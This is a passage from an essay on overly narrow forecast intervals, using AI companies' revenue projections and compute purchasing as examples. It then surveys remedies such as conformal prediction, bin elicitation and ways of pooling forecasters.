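The revision itself contains some information about uncertainty. Between November 2025 and August 2026, the projection for 2028 rose by a factor of about 2.8. By the same test as for the Automated Coder forecasts, but on a logarithmic scale, this one revision would use up the whole variance of an 80% interval from about $19 billion to $260 billion around the old figure. Either the honest interval in November 2025 was at least roughly that wide, or Anthropic's growth in 2026 was a bigger surprise than it should have allowed for. If $70 billion was already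 a high case, as "up to" suggests, the change in the central projection was probably even larger. (Such errors carry over into AI timelines based on the leading company's revenue.)

Investors' own forecasts for Anthropic also changed a lot within a few months. Free Press Journal reports that in the summer they expected "2026 revenue" of $100–120 billion. This must be a run rate rather than calendar-year revenue, because Anthropic's revenue was only about $16 billion in the first half of the year. By October, according to PYMNTS, investors had cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion, but the November figure was already above that. The summer range therefore looks too high and the October figure too low.

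### OpenAI's targets

Jacobs's *OpenAI projects sales of $100 billion by 2028* reports that OpenAI told investors in 2025 to expect revenue of $13 billion that year, $100 billion by 2028 and $200 billion by 2030. The first figure was right, but most of the year had passed when OpenAI gave it. The other two can't be checked yet. All three are single numbers, so there is no interval to grade.

OpenAI had a revenue target of $30 billion for 2026. It missed an internal target for the first quarter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* puts OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as in September and almost 20% below an internal target of roughly $62 billion. In October the company had disclosed a projected revenue gap of around $20 billion.

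OpenAI has probably still beaten its original target for the calendar year. Its run rate was $20 billion at the end of 2025, about $40 billion in the summer and $50 billion from September. If it rose steadily between those dates, revenue for 2026 will be about $37 billion, which is $7 billion above the target. OpenAI can beat this target and still be $12 billion short of its other one because the other is for the run rate in the final quarter, not revenue earned since January.

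The shortfall in the run rate is also small for a forecast error. The target of $62 billion was 1.24 times the outcome of $50 billion, and the run rate had grown 2.5-fold in 11 months. Any sensible interval around the target would have included the outcome. OpenAI didn't publish an interval, and investors treated the miss as bad news about the whole AI industry.

Simple extrapolation would also have predicted OpenAI's revenue well. Jacobs reports that OpenAI expected its revenue to more than triple in 2025, and another tripling would give $39 billion for 2026. OpenAI adds less evidence than a second company normally would, because both companies sold similar products in the same unusual year.

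The two companies' errors can go in opposite directions, however. Strong demand for AI helps both, but they also compete for customers. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue*, notes that OpenAI lost ground to Anthropic in coding and among businesses. When one company gains at the other's expense, their errors partly cancel, so an interval for their combined revenue can be narrower, in relative terms, than an interval for either one.

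### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest survey also asked about three AI companies' combined annualized revenue at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about $29 billion of it.

The survey gave respondents a figure for current revenue that was already out of date. If the starting figure is too low by some factor, the forecast will be too low by the same factor. This matters far more for revenue than for most quantities. If a company's revenue grows tenfold a year, a four-month-old figure is less than half the current one, and if it triples every year, a six-month-old figure is too low by a factor of 1.7.

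A stale baseline probably explains a good part of the miss, and underestimated growth the rest. The baseline could explain the whole miss only if the survey's figure had been about half the true level. Forecasters can correct for a stale baseline by checking the date of the latest figure and extending it to the present before they forecast.

The actual revenue of $30.4 billion fell within 58% of the respondents' 80% intervals, which is a better result than it sounds. Every interval that contained it had an upper end at least 1.9 times the group's median, so most people who gave intervals had allowed for a large surprise. The intervals seem to have been too low more than too narrow. But this is only one outcome, so the 58% is weak evidence of how well the same people would forecast revenue in another year.

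The definition of revenue also matters here. OpenAI earned about $13 billion in calendar 2025 and Anthropic roughly $5 billion. If the survey had asked for calendar revenue and received the same answers, the median of $16 billion would have been only slightly too low.

### Buying computing power ahead of demand

The width of a revenue interval affects how much computing power an AI company should buy. Data centers take a year or two to build, so the company has to commit before it knows the demand. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) quotes Amodei calling this a "real dilemma". Buying too little loses customers, and buying far too much can bankrupt the company.

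Operations researchers know a simple version of this as the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose each unit of computing power that the company lacks costs it S in lost profit, and each unit it doesn't need costs it E. If there is a probability q that demand will be below the amount already ordered, one more unit has an expected benefit of (1 − q) × S and an expected cost of q × E. The company should keep ordering until the two are equal, which gives:

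**best quantile of demand to plan for = S / (S + E)**

If shortage and excess cost the same, the company should plan for the median. If excess costs nine times as much as shortage, it should plan for the 10th percentile. The table applies this to a company with a median demand forecast of $50 billion.

| Cost of shortage : cost of excess | Quantile | Plan if the 80% interval is $25–100 billion | Plan if it is $12.5–200 billion |
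|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 10th | $25 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 1 : 3 | 25th | $35 billion | $24 billion |
| 1 : 1 | 50th | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 3 : 1 | 75th | $72 billion | $104 billion |

The interval's width doesn't affect the order when ordering too much costs the same as ordering too little, but it matters a great deal when the costs differ. If the wide interval is correct but the company is overprecise and believes the narrow one, it will order for $25 billion, thinking there is a 10% chance of having too much, when the real chance is 26%.

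Amodei used the 10th percentile as a test of solvency. In the fuller wording in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*, Anthropic wants to buy an amount that it could still pay for in the 10th percentile scenario, which may be more than it would need to serve demand in that scenario.

Profit margins can make the gap between the two large. In a simplified example Amodei gave Patel, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing power. Half goes to research, and the other half serves customers who pay $150 billion, so each dollar of computing power used for customers supports three dollars of revenue. Suppose the 10th percentile for revenue is $20 billion. Ignoring other costs, the company can afford $20 billion of computing power in that scenario, and it could serve $60 billion of demand if it temporarily paused research and used all of that computing power for customers.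 With these margins, a company could survive revenue at the bottom of Amodei's cone and still serve demand at the top. At half the revenue per dollar of computing power, it could serve only $30 billion.

The newsvendor formula also assumes that every unit of excess costs the same, but here the harm depends on the size of the excess. A small excess does little harm because researchers can use the spare capacity to train better models, while a large one would bankrupt the company, as in Amodei's example of a company that buys $1 trillion of computing power a year and earns $800 billion. Adding a solvency test to the formula is therefore sensible, and raising money helps a company pass it. In June, Amodei called fundraising a buffer against the cone.

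### What the miss cost

Demand in 2026 exceeded the top of the cone, so Anthropic ran short of computing power. Amodei told Chang that a company can usually get more within a month or two. Nolan reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the loss mainly to computing power bought under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than its multi-year deals, and also to $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

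Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes those charges and stock-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%. On quarterly revenue of $17 billion, that drop is about $0.7 billion. This figure leaves out customers who went elsewhere because of server strain, and nobody outside the company knows how many did. Still, $0.7 billion is small for a company with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Buying enough computing capacity for $100 billion of revenue and then earning $20 billion would have been far worse, so planning cautiously was defensible even though the range turned out too low.

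Anthropic has since committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, which is 11 times its November run rate. OpenAI had committed $600 billion by last spring, 12 times its own run rate. In December 2025 Amodei warned that a company could overextend itself if it needed to make $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. Anthropic now projects that it will make about that much in 2028, though it may not need to.

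Whether the commitments pass Amodei's test depends on how many years they cover and how low revenue could be. Spread evenly, they come to $179 billion a year over five years or $90 billion a year over ten. If the 80% interval around the 2028 projection is a factor of 2.8 either way, as in the start-up example, the 10th percentile is about $70 billion, below today's run rate. At that revenue, even if Anthropic spent all of it on these commitments, it would be $20 billion a year short on the ten-year schedule, and its present liquidity could cover the gap for about seven years. On the five-year schedule, it would be $109 billion a year short, and that liquidity would last about 16 months. An interval of a factor of 1.5 either way would put the 10th percentile at $130 billion and make the ten-year schedule look safe.

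## How can intervals that are too narrow be corrected?

Forecasters who correct a narrow interval need a way to decide how much to widen it. They can base the width on past errors, change how they ask for the interval, or combine forecasts from several people or models. Each remedy makes intervals less sharp, and some make them too wide.

### Resizing from past errors

Forecasters often calculate an interval from how closely a model fits past data. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* tested such intervals on 1,001 series from an early forecasting contest. About as many past values as expected fell outside the intervals, but far more future values did. The errors of real forecasts are therefore a better basis for intervals, and the National Hurricane Center uses them for its forecast cone.

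Conformal prediction sets the width by ranking those errors. Suppose a forecaster has four past errors, and the next error is equally likely to take any place when all five are sorted by size. It then has a one-in-five chance of being the largest, so an interval that extends as far from the forecast as the largest past error has an 80% chance of containing the outcome. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) points out that this result is exact even for small samples. It requires only that every order of the errors is equally likely, which statisticians call exchangeability, so the errors don't have to follow a bell curve.

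For example, if past revenue forecasts were off by 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 doublings, the 80% interval around a new forecast of $10 billion extends 1.4 doublings either way, from $3.8 billion to $26 billion.

With n past errors, the forecaster uses the error in this place, counting from the smallest:

**place = (n + 1) × stated probability, rounded up**

With only four past errors, a 90% interval requires the fifth error (5 × 0.9 = 4.5, rounded up), which doesn't exist. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the interval then has to be infinite. An 80% interval therefore needs at least four past errors, a 90% interval nine and a 95% interval 19. The errors must also be comparable, which usually means that they have the same horizon. Collecting four errors from five-year forecasts that don't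 overlap takes 20 years.

These are bare minimums, because the 80% is an average over all the sets of four errors the forecaster might have had. A set of unusually small errors gives intervals that are too narrow. Using a formula from Angelopoulos and Bates, the true coverage of an "80%" interval has an 80% chance of being between 56% and 97% with four errors, 63% and 94% with nine, and about 75% and 85% with 99. They suggest using about 1,000 errors for most purposes. Small samples also tend to make intervals wider. If errors follow a bell curve, the interval from four errors is on average about 14% wider than one based on the true distribution.

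The same method can resize intervals that people state by judgement. The forecaster divides each past error by half the width of the interval stated at the time. Suppose nine outcomes were 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.5 half-widths from the centre, so only five fell inside their intervals. For an 80% interval, the formula gives the eighth-smallest error, so future intervals should be 1.8 times as wide as the forecaster would otherwise state. Questions the forecaster judges to be harder still get wider intervals after this correction.

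Ranking errors by size alone makes intervals wider than necessary if the forecasts are biased, as many forecasts of AI test scores have been. Suppose nine outcomes differed from their forecasts by −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 doublings. Ignoring the signs gives an 80% interval that extends 1.3 doublings on either side of the forecast, a width of 2.6. Keeping the signs gives an interval from 0.2 doublings below the forecast to 1.6 above it, a width of only 1.8. This interval also has an 80% chance of containing the next outcome, because the new error has a one in five chance of being the lowest or highest of the ten.

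Intervals can have correct coverage on average and still fail in the cases that matter most. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine 90% intervals that always contain the outcome for 90% of people and never for the other 10%. Similarly, if the trend in AI progress breaks in one year out of ten, 90% intervals could contain the outcome in every ordinary year and miss it whenever the trend breaks.

### When the trend changes

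The ranking argument fails when the trend changes. If AI progress speeds up, the newest error will probably be larger than the old ones, so the possible rankings of the errors are no longer equally likely. The interval then has less than its stated chance of containing the outcome, and nobody can calculate how much less without knowing how the trend changed.

Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed a method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that adjusts the intervals after every outcome. It changes the miss rate that the forecaster uses to pick an error from the ranking:

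**new miss rate = old miss rate + γ × (target miss rate − result)**

The result is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ sets the size of the steps. With a target miss rate of 20% and a γ of 0.1, a miss lowers the rate by 8 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises the rate by 2 points. The steps cancel out when one outcome in five is a miss.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, using 90% intervals. Over two-year windows, its coverage differed from 90% by about as much as chance alone would produce. When they used a version that never adjusted the rate, coverage was sometimes far from 90%, as with the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

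The adaptive method guarantees only that the long-run share of misses approaches the target, whatever happens to the trend. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee because it applies to the average over the whole series, not to any one forecast. With a γ of 0.1 and 80% intervals, the formula guarantees coverage within five points of the target only after 180 forecasts, or 45 years of quarterly results. This is the worst case, so coverage will usually settle sooner. A larger γ makes coverage settle faster but makes the interval widths vary more from one forecast to the next.

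The method also can't prevent the first miss after a break. Stock traders get a new outcome every day and can recover from a few misses, but someone forecasting the arrival of advanced AI gets only one outcome.

### Asking for the interval differently

Mathematical corrections can work for forecasters with a long record of comparable forecasts, although one reader, commenting on *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges*, calls narrow intervals a psychological problem that no such correction will fix consistently. Few AI forecasters have a long record, but asking a better question doesn't require one.

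The simplest change is to ask for the low and high ends separately, as the survey of finance executives did. In one comparison, 80% intervals contained the true value 39% of the time when people gave a single range and 57% of the time when they gave the two ends separately. Even the latter intervals were much too narrow.

In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided the whole range of possible answers into bins and asked people for the probabilities of each, which had to total 100%. They then calculated a 90% interval by starting with the most likely bin and adding its neighbours.

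| What people estimated | Hits for 90% intervals stated directly | Hits for 90% intervals from bins |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

The experiment on presidents is the best evidence of the three, because everyone in the other two forecast nearly the same outcome, so the hit rates there depend heavily on the actual weather. In the Pittsburgh experiment, asking for two separate limits produced the same hit rate as asking for a single range (74%), although the intervals from separate limits were about as wide as the ones from bins.

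Bins raised coverage by making intervals wider. The midpoints were no closer to the truth in any of the experiments, but the average width rose from 24 to 32 degrees for Pittsburgh and from 18 to 36 years for the presidents. If the errors were bell-shaped, making the directly stated intervals for the presidents about 1.6 times as wide would have raised coverage as much as bins did by doubling the average width. So where past errors are available, resizing the stated intervals may achieve the same coverage as bins with less widening.

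In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) questioned whether filling in bins changes what people believe. People may put some probability in every bin because the form seems to require it. In two of their ten studies, participants first marked the outcomes they thought possible, and more than 60% then gave some probability to outcomes they hadn't marked. Across all ten, filling in bins usually made people slightly more confident in their best guess, perhaps because they saw how much probability they had placed near it.

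The wider intervals are still useful for planning, but their width depends partly on the form's design. When Haran and colleagues used more and narrower bins, people filled in more of them, but the intervals still came out narrower.

Hu and Simmons also found that the width of the intervals people stated directly had almost no correlation with their willingness to bet on their forecasts (−0.05). The probability people gave that the outcome would be close to their forecast correlated more strongly with willingness to bet, though still weakly (0.28). Most of this research used members of the public, so experts may respond differently.

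For AI timelines, the last bins should include "after 2100" and "never", so that nobody has to infer those probabilities from a fitted curve.

Another method is to give a person an interval and ask them how likely it is to contain the answer. If they say 60% and the target is 90%, the next interval is wider, and this repeats until they say 90%. Haran and colleagues report that this reduced overprecision, but that when people went back to stating intervals directly, their intervals were as narrow as before. After using bins, people did state wider intervals (21 years on average, up from 16), but Hu and Simmons couldn't reproduce this effect in a cleaner test.

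### Training and feedback

Practice alone doesn't seem to help. In the experiment on presidents, people's last intervals in a set of eight were no wider than their first. Feedback helps more. Alpert and Raiffa told later groups of students how often the true values had fallen outside their intervals, then tested them again. Misses on the 98% intervals fell from 34% to 19%, and hits on the 50% intervals rose from 34% to 44%. One round of feedback removed nearly half of the excess misses on the 98% intervals, but true values still fell outside them almost ten times as often as they should have.

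Finance executives also widened their intervals after misses, though not nearly enough. AI forecasters can get faster feedback by practising on questions that resolve within weeks, but it isn't clear that the skill carries over to forecasts of ten years or more. They also can't learn from such questions how often a technological trend breaks.

Feedback may work better if it makes particular surprises seem plausible. Hu and Simmons suggest that considering other outcomes isn't enough, because people may still judge those outcomes unlikely. Someone forecasting AI test scores might learn more from seeing that one paper raised the MATH record by 43 points than from being told to consider high scores.

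### Pooling forecasters

When forecasters disagree, the pooling method determines whether the pooled interval reflects their disagreement. Suppose Fay expects advanced AI in 2030 and Gus expects it in 2040. Both forecasts are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 2 years.

Averaging quantiles means averaging the forecasters' 10th percentiles, medians and so on. Fay's 10th percentile is 2027.4 and Gus's is 2037.4, so the pooled 10th percentile is 2032.4. The pooled forecast is centred on 2035, and its standard deviation is still 2 years. If Gus's forecast had been centred on 2060, the pooled centre would be later but the standard deviation would still be 2 years.

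Averaging probabilities means taking, for each date, the average of the two chances that AI arrives by then. For two forecasters, Cooke (2022) gives the variance in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*:

**variance = average of the two variances + (distance between the centres)² / 4**

Here that is 4 + 10²/4 = 29, so the standard deviation is about 5.4 years.

| Pooling method | Centre | Standard deviation | 80% interval | Chance of arrival from 2033 to 2037 |
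|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the quantiles | 2035 | 2 years | 2032.4 to 2037.6 | 68% |
| Average the probabilities | 2035 | 5.4 years | 2028.3 to 2041.7 | 7% |

Averaging quantiles gives a 68% chance to years that Fay and Gus each consider unlikely. If either person's forecast is correct, the 80% interval from averaged quantiles has only an 11% chance of containing the date, while the interval from averaged probabilities has an 80% chance.

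Averaging quantiles is better when the forecasters are well calibrated and differ only because each has some independent information. Their errors then partly cancel, so the midpoint is more accurate than either forecast. If each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 2 years, the midpoint's error has a standard deviation of 1.4 years. An 80% interval from averaged quantiles would then be too wide already, containing the outcome 93% of the time, and averaging probabilities would make it wider still. But two such forecasters would disagree by ten years or more only about once in 2,500 cases. A gap as large as Fay and Gus's is therefore strong evidence that at least one of them is overprecise or biased, so averaging probabilities is safer.

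Evidence from real forecasts is mixed on whether averaging quantiles works better than averaging probabilities. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* used economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation and found that averaging quantiles did better, whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident. Cooke found the opposite in 49 studies, in which 530 experts answered 580 questions from their own fields, all with known answers. A statistical test rejected the calibration of the averaged quantiles in 28 of these studies and that of the averaged probabilities in two.

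The quality of the individual forecasts probably explains much of the difference. Only 26% of Cooke's experts passed the same test on their own. Averaging their quantiles gives an interval about as wide as the typical expert's, so it is also too narrow. Forecasts of advanced AI seem closer to those of Cooke's experts, since people disagree by decades and get little feedback. However, most of Cooke's studies had fewer than 20 questions, so passing the test is only weak evidence of good calibration.

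Averaging probabilities also made the forecasts much less sharp. They scored 0.49 on Cooke's measure of how informative forecasts are, compared with 1.03 for averaging quantiles. Giving more weight to experts who had done well on the test questions scored 1.01 and failed the calibration test in only three studies. However, Cooke chose the weights and measured the results on the same questions, which overstates the method's performance. The method also depends on test questions that predict skill on the real one, and short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament showed no link with beliefs about long-run risks.

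Neither average corrects an error that everyone shares. If Fay and Gus had both said 2030, either method would have left the standard deviation at 2 years. Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl note that averaged probabilities remain overconfident when the forecasters are overconfident and not very diverse. They suggest dropping the most central forecasts, which widens the combined forecast. When forecasters are independent and well calibrated, the median of their probabilities can be a better choice than the mean, since *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that it is better calibrated and sharper.

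### Mixing models and allowing for a change of trend

An interval from one model depends on that model being right. A forecaster can allow for other possibilities by giving each model a probability and averaging their forecasts, as with Fay's and Gus's. *Forecast Combination* (2016) describes a cruder method that takes the lower of two models' lower ends and the higher of their upper ends. This interval has at least the stated coverage if either model is right, but it is wider than necessary when both are good.

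Forecasting competitions support mixing, though mainly for central forecasts. In *The M4 Competition* (2018), 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, and the 95% intervals of the two most accurate methods contained about 95% of outcomes. *A simple combination of univariate models* describes an entry that took the median of four standard models' forecasts and intervals, and came sixth for both its central forecasts and its intervals. In *Forecasting in social settings*, Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) report that averaging just two standard methods was almost as accurate, on one measure, as the method that came second.

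Competitors in the M4 forecasting competition could learn from a large collection of mostly unrelated series. AI forecasters have a few short, closely related series, and models fitted to the same recent trend will all miss if that trend breaks. Forecasters can therefore explicitly include the chance of a break when they set their intervals.

Suppose a task time horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, which is about the rate METR estimated in January, and a one-year forecast has a standard deviation of half a doubling. The forecaster then adds some chance that the pace will double.

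| Chance that the pace doubles | 80% interval for growth over the year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5-fold to 11-fold |
| 5% | 4.5-fold to 12-fold |
| 10% | 4.6-fold to 21-fold |
| 20% | 4.7-fold to 48-fold |

A 5% chance of an upward break barely changes an 80% interval, because the interval leaves out the top 10% of outcomes. At 20%, the upper end is more than four times as high. Forecasters who disagree slightly about how likely a break is can therefore seem to disagree hugely about AI progress. The forecaster should also include the chance of a slowdown, which would reduce the lower end.

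A few years of data aren't enough to estimate the chance of a break in the trend precisely, so forecasters have to rely partly on judgement. Stating that estimate separately at least lets readers substitute their own.

Publishing several quantiles also shows how a mixture changes the tails. Adding a 5% chance of a break would hardly change a forecaster's 80% interval, but the upper end of the 95% interval would rise sharply. *The M5 uncertainty competition* required nine quantiles, from the 0.5th to the 99.5th percentile, for 42,840 series of Walmart's sales. These gave a median and 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals. In *Evaluating quantile forecasts in the M5 uncertainty competition*, Chen, Gaba and colleagues (2022) assessed the entries separately at different quantiles.

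### When the correction goes too far

Combining several of these remedies can make intervals too wide, even though each may be reasonable alone. For example, a forecaster might ask for forecasts in bins, average the probabilities of people who were already well calibrated, and then multiply the interval's width by a factor estimated from four errors. Taylor and Meng call the extra spread from averaging probabilities a significant limitation of that method. Published intervals can also be too wide, as the Bank of England's early fan charts were at the one-year horizon.

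The interval score shows what excessive width costs. The table assumes bell-shaped errors and correctly centred 80% intervals.

| Width compared with the correct width | Coverage | Average score compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 33% | 50% worse |
| Half | 48% | 26% worse |
| Correct | 80% | – |
| One and a half times | 95% | 15% worse |
| Double | 99% | 47% worse |

By this score, doubling the width of a correct interval is worse than halving it. A forecaster whose intervals are half as wide as they should be would gain a lot by doubling them, but would lose more than half of that gain by tripling them instead.

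Intervals that are too wide also lead to bad decisions. The company with a median demand forecast of $50 billion plans for the 10th percentile. If its correct 80% interval is $25–100 billion but it widens this to $12.5–200 billion to be safe, it will buy enough computing power for only $12.5 billion of demand. It will think the chance of buying too much is 10%, when the real chance is about 0.5%, and it will almost certainly turn customers away.
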